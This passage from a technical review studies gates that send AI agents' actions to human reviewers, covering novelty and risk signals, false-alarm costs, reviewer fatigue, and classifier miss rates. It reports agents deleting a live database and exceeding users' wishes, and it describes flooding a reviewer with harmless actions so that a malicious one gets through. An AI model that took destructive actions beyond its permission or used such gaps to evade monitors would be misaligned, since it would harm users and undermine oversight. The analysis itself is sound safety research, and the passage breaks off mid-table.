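where *L* is a fixed number. In other words, if the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the added risk is at most proportional to how different the two situations are. If *L* is 0.01 and the distance is 2, copying adds at most two percentage points of risk.

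This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks for help less and less often becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into more groups than the agent has questions, and advice about one group doesn't help with another, so the agent has to guess in most groups. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but with a 0.1% risk at each of 10,000 steps, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 0.01%.

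The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. (The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations aren't too concentrated. Both measure how many different patterns of choices a class can produce.) The agent uses a standard learning algorithm to pick a policy from the class, giving more weight to policies that have matched the mentor, and sometimes asks the mentor at random to check them. Before acting, it also looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor demonstrated the action the agent is about to take, and asks the mentor if that situation is too different from the current one.

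The learning algorithm makes mistakes rare. Because the agent asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, its remaining mistakes occur in familiar ones, where local generalization limits the harm. A novelty detector can therefore reduce danger without predicting it. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's total added risk, compared with the mentor's, approaches zero as *T* grows, and so does the share of steps on which it asks for help.

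However, the frequency of questions can fall very slowly. The proven upper limit on the share of steps with a question shrinks roughly in proportion to *T* to the power −1/(4*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. Halving this limit takes about 64 times as many steps with one feature and about four trillion times as many with ten.

### When a dangerous situation looks familiar

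The local generalization assumption rules out dangers that look familiar. Suppose *L* is 0.1, and copying an action from an earlier situation would certainly cause catastrophe in a new one where the mentor's own choice would be perfectly safe. By the formula, the two situations must then be at least 10 units apart. If they are closer, the assumption is false. The agent may then treat the earlier situation as a safe precedent and act without asking, and the proof puts no limit on the damage.

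Whether the assumption holds depends on how the situation is described. In Grigorev's case, no value of *L* can satisfy the formula if the description leaves out the swapped record. With the record included, deleting duplicates and deleting the live platform can be far apart, and the agent would ask.

Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives a medical example of the problem. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rose abruptly above 3 mm, local generalization could fail when spots were described by size alone, but a better description would put the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this description, only to have a detector that measures how unfamiliar a situation is. Plaut leaves open whether existing novelty detectors measure the right kind of distance, and says it is unrealistic to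 expect the perfect measurement that the proof requires.

This reply saves the theorem, but the difficulty is now in building the detector. To place a 3 mm spot far from a 3.1 mm spot, the detector has to be sensitive to exactly the differences that change the danger. We have no reason to expect that sensitivity from a detector that responds to how strange an input looks.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that doing so is impossible in general, even for learnable policies. Plaut illustrates a related problem with an agent that must choose between two untried actions without a mentor. One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which.

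The agenda describes two extensions. One covers agents that must earn rewards and whose actions permanently change their surroundings. The other, by Liaw and Plaut, replaces the mentor with a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. That agent first explores situations close to its training data. The proof assumes that rewards change gradually with distance and that each situation is drawn independently from the same distribution. Both extensions still require similar situations to have similar risks. Plaut notes that this kind of smoothness does not represent close calls well, where two situations are nearly identical but only one ends in irreparable harm.

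### What a trained ensemble lacks

Plaut and colleagues' agent asks for help based on distance, not disagreement, so their theorem supports asking when models disagree only if disagreement reliably rises with distance. In ensembles, it often doesn't. For example, networks trained on digits agreed that the letter "I" was a 1. Plaut reports that in a later version of the CoinRun experiments, using an ensemble to decide when to ask did no better than asking at random.

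The proofs about disagreement apply to learners that compare every hypothesis on a list, or every plausible one, whereas a deep ensemble contains only a few networks that its training happened to find. In the game CoinRun, a learner that kept both "reach the coin" and "run to the right" as hypotheses would have asked for help as soon as they recommended different moves, but a trained ensemble might contain only networks that run to the right, which would agree with each other and so not trigger a request for help.

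For a particular action, Bengio and colleagues' rule doesn't need the true theory if some other kept theory predicts at least as much harm. But a small ensemble may not include such a theory. Suppose that 10% of the networks a training process could produce would predict a certain harm. Five independently trained networks would then all miss it 59% of the time. If the share is 1%, all five would miss it 95% of the time, and 50 networks would all miss it 61% of the time. If the process never produces such a network, training more networks doesn't help.

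The theoretical learners also improve with every answer, because they discard or downgrade the hypotheses that were wrong. A gate built from fixed models doesn't learn from the answers, so it can call a human about the same harmless disagreement every day. The proofs that questions become rarer therefore don't apply to it.

A designer could search for the missing hypothesis instead of hoping that training produces it. Detectron, like Rosenfeld and Garg's critic, trains a model to fit the old data and disagree on the new. A gate could similarly train a model to fit everything known so far while predicting that the proposed action is harmful. If the training succeeded, the data would not have ruled out the harm. But a large network can fit its training data and still predict almost anything about a new case, so such a gate might block nearly every action. The theory prevents this by giving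 far-fetched hypotheses little prior weight, but nobody assigns such weights to the members of an ordinary ensemble.

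## Does a separate estimate of risk improve the gate?

A separate estimate of risk probably improves a disagreement gate, because it can stop dangerous but familiar actions on which the models agree. The evidence comes from small robot experiments, in which "risk" usually means the chance of failing a task. Disagreement is still useful, because a risk estimate is least reliable in unfamiliar situations, for which nobody has supplied examples of harm.

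### Using variance as a substitute for risk

Much of this work builds on DAgger, a method for training a robot to imitate an expert. The expert and the learner share control of the robot, and a rule decides at each step which of them acts. The expert supplies the right action for the situations the robot reaches, and the learner retrains on the growing collection of these examples. In one variant, SafeDAgger, the expert takes over when the learner's action is too far from the expert's.

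Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) argued in *EnsembleDAgger* that a fixed limit on how far a learner may stray from the expert is too cautious in some states and not cautious enough in others. A robot can safely stray 20 centimetres from the expert's path in the middle of a room, but not beside a wall. Their learner is an ensemble that acts only if the variance of its members' actions is low and their mean action is close to the expert's. Otherwise the expert takes over.

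The researchers compared the two rules by training ten networks to balance a simulated pendulum, setting each rule to let the learner act in the same share of all possible states. The variance rule let the learner act near states in the training data. The distance rule also let it act in scattered, often dangerous states where its action happened to match the expert's. In a second simulation, of a running robot, the variance rule also produced better learners for the same loss of performance during training. But that simulation did not define unsafe states, so the researchers used the robot's score instead.

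These results suggest that variance tracks familiarity. Menda and colleagues link familiarity to safety by assuming that the expert keeps a margin from danger, so that unfamiliar states are more likely to be close to it. They acknowledge that this conflates safety with familiarity, and that it fails at bottlenecks, where the expert often has to pass close to danger. The members may have plenty of training data there and so agree, even though a small error could cause a failure. The distance rule might still catch the error, but it needs the expert's action at every step, so it doesn't save a human expert any work.

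*CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026) updates this approach without adding a separate estimate of risk. It trains the members to keep their actions within a set distance of the expert's, which makes the variance threshold easier to choose. It also blends the expert's and the members' actions instead of switching abruptly between them. In a real-world test, a person taught a four-legged robot to scoop up three balls with a net. Under EnsembleDAgger, the learner took control too early and made mistakes, and the person's attempts to regain control made the robot move suddenly and hit walls. With CubeDAgger, training was safe, and the resulting policies scooped up all three balls in 8 of 15 tests. However, Kobayashi ran EnsembleDAgger only once, because it was so tiring for the person.

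Blending works badly when several actions are good. The five driving models split three to two over which way to pass a box, all equally confident, and Kobayashi's formula would steer the car only about 0.3 degrees to the left, almost straight at the box.

### Adding the chance of failure

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, deal with bottlenecks by giving the gate two scores. For the first, they train five networks on random resamples of the expert's demonstrations and calculate the variance of the networks' actions. They define novelty as this disagreement and don't separately measure how unusual a situation is.

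The second score is risk. Another network estimates *Q*, the probability that the robot will complete its task if it takes a given action and then continues on its own. Risk is 1 − *Q*. For each recorded step, training moves *Q* towards a target:

target = 1 if the task is complete, and otherwise 0.9999 × *Q* at the next step

This passes information about success backwards from the end of an attempt. If the robot often gets stuck after reaching a certain position, *Q* becomes low there, even if the demonstrations passed through that position many times.

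The designer sets a budget for calls to the human, such as 1% of steps. The software sets the novelty threshold so that only 1% of the states the robot has visited exceed it, and sets the risk threshold the same way. The gate calls the human if either score exceeds its threshold, so the total can approach 2%.

Hoque and colleagues trust the risk estimate only near the states it was trained on, so they use it only where novelty is low. A novel state goes to the human whatever the estimated risk is. The human keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the human's own and the estimated risk has fallen below its median.

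This score measures the risk of failing to finish a task, not danger. A designer could train the same kind of network to predict injuries or damage, but would need examples of them.

### What each signal contributed

Hoque and colleagues tested the gate on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder. It learned from 30 demonstrations and then practised for 10,000 steps with a human available. The researchers repeated the experiment without novelty and without risk, and did the same for a block-stacking task:

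| | Both signals | Without novelty | Without risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Placing a ring** | | | |
| Successes after training, no human | 73 of 100 | 49 of 100 | 49 of 100 |
| Successes after training, human available | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Successes during training, human available | 76 of 86 | 62 of 80 | 72 of 81 |
| Human actions during training | 4,153 | 2,555 | 936 |
| **Stacking blocks** | | | |
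| Successes after training, no human | 52 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 31 of 100 |
| Successes during training, human available | 111 of 120 | 23 of 69 | 47 of 79 |
| Human actions during training | 4,196 | 1,922 | 841 |

The tests without a human measure how much the robot learned from earlier help, not how well the gate stops failures. The robot also received much more help when the gate used both signals, partly because the rule for handing back control uses risk too. Part of the improvement from 49 to 73 may therefore come from more help rather than better-timed help.

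The test with a human available after training is closer to how a safety gate works. Novelty mattered more in that test, since removing it led to eight fewer successes and removing risk led to only two fewer. But with only 20 attempts, the difference for risk could be due to chance. If risk made no difference, both failures would still occur in the version without it about a quarter of the time.

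The loss of eight successes is harder to attribute to chance, but the version without novelty also called the human only 12 times in 20 attempts, compared with 27 times for the version with both signals and 30 for the one without risk. A test of which signal better identifies when to call would have to give each version the same number of calls.

The success rates during training come from larger samples, although the robot was still learning. Removing the risk signal barely changed success on the ring task (89% of attempts, compared with 88% with both signals), but reduced success at stacking blocks from 93% to 59%. Removing the novelty signal lowered success in both tasks. So the benefit of adding a risk estimate to disagreement seems to depend on the task.

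### The burden on the human

Hoque and colleagues define the human's burden as

*B* = *C* × (*L* + *I*)

where *C* is the expected number of times per attempt that the human has to take over, *L* is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and *I* is the number of actions the human takes each time. Time is measured in steps, with one action per step.

The formula shows when a few long interruptions are better than many short ones. While learning to place the ring, ThriftyDAgger called the human 84 times for a total of 4,153 actions, and SafeDAgger called 334 times for 1,540 actions. The total burden is 84*L* + 4,153 for ThriftyDAgger and 334*L* + 1,540 for SafeDAgger, so ThriftyDAgger's is lower only if each switch adds more than about ten steps (*L* > 10).

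The researchers also had ten people supervise three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. The people played until a robot asked for help. In a fourth condition, they had no game and watched the robots continuously, deciding for themselves when to step in. These are the averages per person:

| Who decides when the human takes over | Times the human took over | Tasks the robots completed | Card pairs found |
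|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| The human | 10.6 | 5.1 | no game |

People also reported less frustration and mental effort with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than in the other two conditions. With SafeDAgger, they felt the robots kept asking for help in very similar situations.

The study suggests that a gate can choose better moments for human intervention than a person who has to watch three robots at once. It doesn't show that adding a risk estimate improves on using disagreement alone, because SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger both predict how far the robot's action will be from the human's, and the study didn't include a version of ThriftyDAgger with only one signal.

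### Where the examples of harm come from

A risk estimate has to learn from bad outcomes or from people's judgements of what is unsafe. ThriftyDAgger and TAIL-Safe's safety score both learn from the robot's own successful and failed attempts. Collecting failures this way is acceptable with a simulated ring, but not when a failure means an agent has deleted a live database.

Ablett, Marić and Kelly (2020), in *Fighting Failures with FIRE*, train a network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the robot's. The system predicts a failure when the robot's behaviour has looked unlike the expert's for a certain number of steps in a row. Human feedback adjusts that number. A false alarm raises it by one, and a miss lowers it by three because misses matter more.

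They compared this predictor with the variance of ten policies on three simulated tasks, using 200 attempts at each. Neither was always better. An alarm that went off if either signal was high generally performed at least reasonably well, which supports ThriftyDAgger's way of combining signals. However, the network needed about 30 to 50 suspicious steps in a row to predict failures well, and the tasks lasted only 70 or 80 steps, so some warnings would come late.

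The method in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) needs far fewer examples. A person watches recorded or simulated flights of a small drone and stops any that look unsafe. The software stores the last state of each stopped flight and raises an alarm if a new state is too close to a stored one.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting thresholds with a guaranteed error rate, determines what counts as too close. Suppose the person has stopped 25 flights and the designer accepts a miss rate of 20%. The software measures the distance from each of the 25 unsafe states to the nearest other one. It uses the 21st smallest distance as the threshold, because 21/26 is just over 80%. If future unsafe states arise in the same way as the recorded ones, the next one is equally likely to take any of the 26 places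 in the ranking, so the alarm misses at most 20% of unsafe flights on average.

With 25 examples, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1/26, or about 4%. Guaranteeing a miss rate of 0.1% would take 999 examples. The guarantee also covers only what the person considers unsafe, which would not have included the command Grigorev approved.

Feldman and colleagues also tested whether adding examples of harm improves on novelty detection alone. In simulated flights around obstacles, they compared a novelty detector, which used only the distance to the nearest safe state, with an alarm that also used the distance to the nearest unsafe state. Both had the same guaranteed miss rate. The novelty detector raised more false alarms because a drone could start a safe flight far from any recorded one. This supports using a risk signal more directly than the ThriftyDAgger experiments do, although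 the novelty detector measured distance, not disagreement.

### Why the two signals complement each other

Without examples from a situation, a risk estimate can only extrapolate. Feldman and colleagues showed that this extrapolation can fail. They recorded unsafe flights only from one half of a room, and the miss rate rose far above the 5% target as more test flights started in the other half, where the drone hit different obstacles. When a quarter of the recorded flights had started in that other half, the miss rate stayed near 5%.

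Extrapolation is even riskier if software searches for actions with a low risk score. Feldman and colleagues tried an older method that trains a safety critic, a network that predicts future danger, and switches to the actions the critic rates least risky. The drone still collided in 50% of flights, compared with 52% for the original controller, although the predicted risk stayed low. The researchers suspect that the search found unfamiliar actions whose risk the critic underestimated. Their own method, which steers back towards recorded safe flights, reduced collisions to 14%. However, the critic had only 25 unsafe examples to learn from, whereas the older method's designers had used several hundred.

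A novelty signal can catch many situations in which the risk estimate has nothing to go on, and the risk estimate can catch familiar dangers. Consider again the invented agent that takes 10,000 actions, with a gate that escalates all 1,000 novel ones. Suppose we add a risk estimate that detects 60 of the 90 familiar harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the familiar safe ones:

| | Escalated actions | Recall | Precision |
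|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty alone | 1,000 | 69% | 20% |
| Novelty or risk | 1,238 | 90% | 21% |

The reviewer has about a quarter more work, but the gate misses 30 harmful actions instead of 90. This improvement depends on the risk estimate being good in familiar situations. If it flagged 20% of the familiar safe actions, the gate would escalate 2,842 actions and precision would fall to 9%.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues combined their two signals differently, raising an alarm only if both were high. This reduces false alarms in unfamiliar but safe scenes. But if one signal is novelty, a gate that requires both will miss familiar dangers. Neither combination helps when the models agree in an unfamiliar situation and the risk estimate is wrongly low. This could happen with a new kind of obstacle that resembles open space.

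### The spread of the estimates or the worst one

A designer can also train several risk estimators and compare them. The gate could then act on their spread, on the highest estimate, or on a mixture such as the mean plus twice the standard deviation:

| Estimated risk from five models | Standard deviation | Mean plus twice the standard deviation | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% | 0 | 2% | 2% |
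| 32%, 32%, 32%, 32%, 32% | 0 | 32% | 32% |
| 2%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 32% | 12 points | 32% | 32% |
| 32%, 32%, 32%, 32%, 2% | 12 points | 50% | 32% |

As in the theoretical bounds on harm, the highest estimate catches a danger that all five models detect, while the standard deviation misses it. The mixture also works in the first three cases, but it gives the highest score when one model is unusually optimistic. That may be sensible if any disagreement means the models lack relevant data, but the score no longer estimates the probability of harm.

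In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) use a pessimistic rule in practice. They first train a backup controller and an ensemble of safety critics in simulation, where crashes do no damage. The critics predict a range of outcomes, such as how many steps the backup controller would need to bring a drone to a safe position. While a second controller learns to reach targets, the backup controller takes over if the average of the worst 10% of these outcomes is too high.

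A learner that balanced a pole on a moving cart made at most 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps, and one that flew a drone made at most 7 in a million. Some runs had none. The result for the cart depended heavily on the backup controller, ranging from no mistakes in three runs with the best one to more than 25 with the worst.

Every mistake the researchers analysed with the cart happened after the backup controller had taken over, so the switch had come too late. In a failure they describe as typical, the critics disagreed enormously beforehand, which suggests that they had little training data for that situation. The researchers propose adding disagreement to the switching rule. The rate of false alarms is unknown, because one example can't show how often the critics disagree as much when nothing goes wrong.

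Averaging may explain why such strong disagreement didn't trigger the switch earlier. Suppose four critics predict that the backup controller will need 20 steps in their worst cases, and a fifth predicts 200. If the software averages the five worst cases, it gets 56 steps and doesn't switch at a threshold of 70. If it pools all the predictions before taking the worst 10%, it gets 200 and switches. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues' definition fits either calculation.

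Acting on the highest estimate would avoid this dilution, but a single bad estimator could then cause false alarms. If each model wrongly rates 2% of safe actions as dangerous, and these mistakes are independent, a gate with five models escalates about 10% of safe actions. With 50 models, it escalates 64%. Adding models to catch more dangers also adds false alarms, unless the designer raises the limit or ignores the most extreme estimates.

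Caution also limited the learner's progress in the cart experiment. When the backup controller took over at a predicted 30 steps, the learner made no mistakes in any run but reached few of its targets. When the limit was 70 steps for both taking over and handing back control, it reached more targets but made far more mistakes. The best compromise was to take over at 70 steps and hand back control only below 30. But for the drone, using the same limit for both was safer.

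## What do false alarms cost, and where should the threshold sit?

False alarms waste reviewers' time, and reviewers who see too many may stop checking the real alarms carefully. The threshold should sit where the harm a review is likely to prevent equals the burden of doing it. Disagreement alone isn't enough to set the threshold, because it doesn't measure how much harm an action could do.

### When is a review worth its cost?

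Suppose an action would cause harm with probability *p*, and the harm would cost *H*. A reviewer stops a harmful action with probability *r*. Each review costs *c*, which includes the reviewer's time, the delay, and any good actions the reviewer wrongly blocks. Without a review, the expected loss is *pH*. With one, it is *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*H*, because some harmful actions still get through. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

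*p* × *rH* > *c*

Here *rH* is the harm that a review avoids if the action is harmful. Dividing by *rH* gives the threshold *c*/(*rH*), and escalation is justified when *p* is greater than this.

Now suppose a review costs €1 and the reviewer stops 80% of harmful actions. Suppose also that a company's records show the same pattern for every kind of action: 0.01% turn out harmful when all five models in the gate agree, and 1% when one dissents. These are the expected savings from a review:

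| Action | Cost if harmful | Escalate if the probability of harm exceeds | Saving when all five agree | Saving when one dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a project file | €25 | 5% | €0.002 | €0.20 |
| Changing a customer's order | €1,000 | 0.125% | €0.08 | €8 |
| Making a bank transfer | €50,000 | 0.0025% | €4 | €400 |

Disagreement changes the decision only for the customer's order. The transfer is always worth a €1 review, even when the models are unanimous, and the file read never is. If one disagreement threshold applied to all three, a strict setting would waste time on file reads, and even the strictest would let unanimous transfers run without review.

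According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued for escalating only higher-impact or uncertain actions. A rule that multiplies impact by probability is slightly different, because it wouldn't send an uncertain action to a reviewer if the consequences were trivial.

The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing €50,000 like a certain loss of €500. A business that could not survive the larger loss should escalate sooner than the rule implies.

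Claude Code, the agent that deleted Grigorev's database, now has an "auto mode" that sorts actions roughly by consequence. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read, search and edit files inside the project without a check, though reading and searching are not limited to the project. Edits are allowed there because the user can undo them with version control. A classifier, a language model told what to block, checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions before they run.

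Such a list can be wrong about consequences, since some files contain passwords and some edits change how a live system behaves. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the missed actions were file edits that the classifier never checked.

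### When almost every alert is false

Suppose agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A gate catches 80% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It raises 80 real alerts and 4,995 false ones, or 5,075 in total, so only 1.6% are real. Reviewing them at one minute each takes about 85 hours, a full day's work for about eleven people.

For half the alerts to be real, the gate could flag no more than 80 of the 99,900 safe actions. That is 0.08%, about one-sixtieth of the original 5% rate. Catching more of the harmful actions hardly helps. If the gate caught all 100 and still flagged 5% of the safe ones, 2% of its alerts would be real.

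In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) made this argument about software that detects network break-ins. He imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If the software detects every intrusive record and wrongly flags one innocent record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. If it detects only 70% of intrusive records, the figure is still 58%. But if it flags one innocent record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, even if it detects every intrusive record.

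Anthropic's published error rates show what a working system can achieve. The classifier has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Here is how those rates would work out in the invented example:

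| Gate | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, flags 5% of safe actions | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% | 85 hours |
| Catches 80%, flags 0.08% | 80 | 80 | 50% | 2.7 hours |
| Anthropic's first stage (93.4%, 8.5%) | 93 | 8,492 | 1.1% | 143 hours |
| Anthropic's two stages (83%, 0.4%) | 83 | 400 | 17% | 8 hours |

The second stage saves 135 hours of review a day but lets ten more harmful actions through. By the cost rule, that is worthwhile if those ten actions would do little damage, but not if they include deleting a database.

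The miss rate also depends heavily on the test. It was 17% for the 52 real actions, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. For 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, it was 5.7%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had consented to.

Auto mode also makes false alarms less disruptive. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task, so most false alarms lead to a retry instead of taking a minute of someone's time. Because retries also give a bad plan more chances to get past the classifier, auto mode brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

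A gate can be worth running even when most of its alerts are false. If each review costs €1 and the reviewer stops 80% of harmful actions, checking the 5,075 alerts is worthwhile when the average harm is more than about €80. But a reviewer who sees 62 false alarms for every real one may stop fewer than 80%.

### What happens to reviewers' attention

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These figures don't prove carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one action in 1,000 were harmful.

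A more direct test used 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts.

If reviewers in the invented example did as badly as these testers, they would stop only 11 of the 80 harmful actions the gate escalated. The average harm would then have to exceed about €470, instead of €80, to justify the reviews.

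The testers may have been less careful than real users because they had no work of their own to protect. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the automated alternative. But its figures from real use are consistent with the result. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

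A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. More attention may not have helped in those cases, or in Grigorev's.

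A controlled experiment gives a more mixed picture of what false alarms do. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 people, recruited mainly through a university, judged 50 simulated security alerts. For one group, half the alerts were false. For the other, 86% were. Nobody told the participants how reliable the alerts were. These are the medians:

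| | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks recognised | 83% | 86% |
| Share of the participant's escalations that were real attacks | 80% | 33% |
| Time for all 50 alerts | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

More false alarms made people slower and led them to pass on more false alarms. The average share of attacks they recognised fell from 78% to 69%, but the experiment was too small to tell whether that was chance. It also lasted only an hour, and people may stay more alert when hunting for attacks in a short experiment than when approving commands all day.

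Repeated alerts may do more than a heavy workload to make people ignore alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than a million reminders that medical software had shown to 112 clinicians. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference. The study was observational, so other differences between the clinicians could explain these results, and rejecting a reminder can be the right decision. Still, the results suggest that people may start to ignore gates built from fixed models, because these can raise the same harmless disagreement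 every day.

Reducing the number of prompts doesn't guarantee better decisions either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved actions one at a time. Others first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

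The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but people with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions. They had mostly chosen "ask", and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anybody, so the study doesn't rule out fatigue, but it does show that people also approve unwanted actions for other reasons.

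If reviewers tire, a gate can escalate too much even when reviews cost nothing. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the gate escalated all 125 deliberately difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it escalated only the 64% it scored as riskiest, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan points out that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and still needs to be tested with people.

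In the same simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. When the gate escalated 88% of routine actions, the tired reviewer approved the attack 40% of the time, but when the gate escalated 26%, the reviewer always caught it. A gate that responds to novelty may be especially easy to flood, because an attacker only has to send harmless requests that look strange.

### Can models decide when to ask?

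An agent could apply the cost rule itself and interrupt a person only when a review seems worthwhile. *Act or Escalate?* tested how well language models do this. The test gives every error the same cost and treats the reviewer as always right, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%.

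Eight models from four families predicted real human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled, a lender approved a loan or readers considered a comment toxic. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. It also received a hint about how predictable the case was, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700.

The researchers estimated how accurate the hint had to be before each model escalated only half the time. This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, so they would probably escalate most decisions even if they were always right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. The test gave the models no information about costs, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. But a company that replaced one model with another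 could get far more or far fewer escalations without changing its instructions.

The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. The researchers removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate from how often it escalated. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). GPT-5-mini's estimate was close on average, at 80% compared with a real accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

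Stating the costs helped, mainly when the models also reasoned at length. These are the shares of escalation decisions that followed the 75% rule:

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples that used the accuracy in the hint to compare expected costs. It then made almost no mistakes, even on film recommendations, which it had not been trained on. But without the hint, it made up an accuracy, usually 75% to 85%, and followed the rule only 48% to 68% of the time when an error cost four times as much as a review. It had learned the arithmetic but not how to tell when it was likely to be wrong. Agents seldom get such a hint in real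 work. Disagreement among models could supply one if somebody had measured how often each level of disagreement led to harm.

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested the simpler approach of letting agents quit. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with harmless but incomplete instructions. In one, the user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Some agents had no explicit option to quit, some could quit at any time, and some had instructions to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely.

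The explicit instructions raised the average safety score by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered the average helpfulness score by only 0.03. Merely offering the option raised safety by 0.17. Models responded very differently to the explicit instructions:

| Model | Tasks quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 |
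| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.79 → 0.83 |

The small loss of helpfulness is weak evidence of how much harm false alarms do. The scoring instructions gave 2 points out of 3 for helpfulness to an agent that quit a risky, ambiguous task to ask for clarification. If the language-model judge considered every task risky and ambiguous, an agent that always quit could score 2, more than any of the 12 models scored without the option to quit. The test also contained no ordinary safe tasks. An agent that quit 5% of such tasks would cause about as many needless interruptions as the gate in the base-rate example.

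### Harmless changes and alert budgets

A gate that tracks novelty raises more alarms whenever something changes, even if the danger stays the same. Suppose again that agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. On a normal day, 1,000 actions look novel, including 40 of the harmful ones. The gate escalates all 1,000 and misses the other 60 harmful actions. Then the company renames its folders, which makes another 20,000 actions look novel. Only 12 of these are harmful, the same number as before the change. The gate now raises 21,000 alerts, which would take 350 hours to review at one minute each.

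An operator could respond by raising the threshold until the gate again produces 1,000 alerts a day. Such an alert budget keeps the work manageable, and ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds in a similar way. But if the renamed folders look as strange to the models as the old novel cases did, the gate now picks 1,000 actions more or less at random from the 21,000:

| | Alerts | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed |
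|---|---|---|---|
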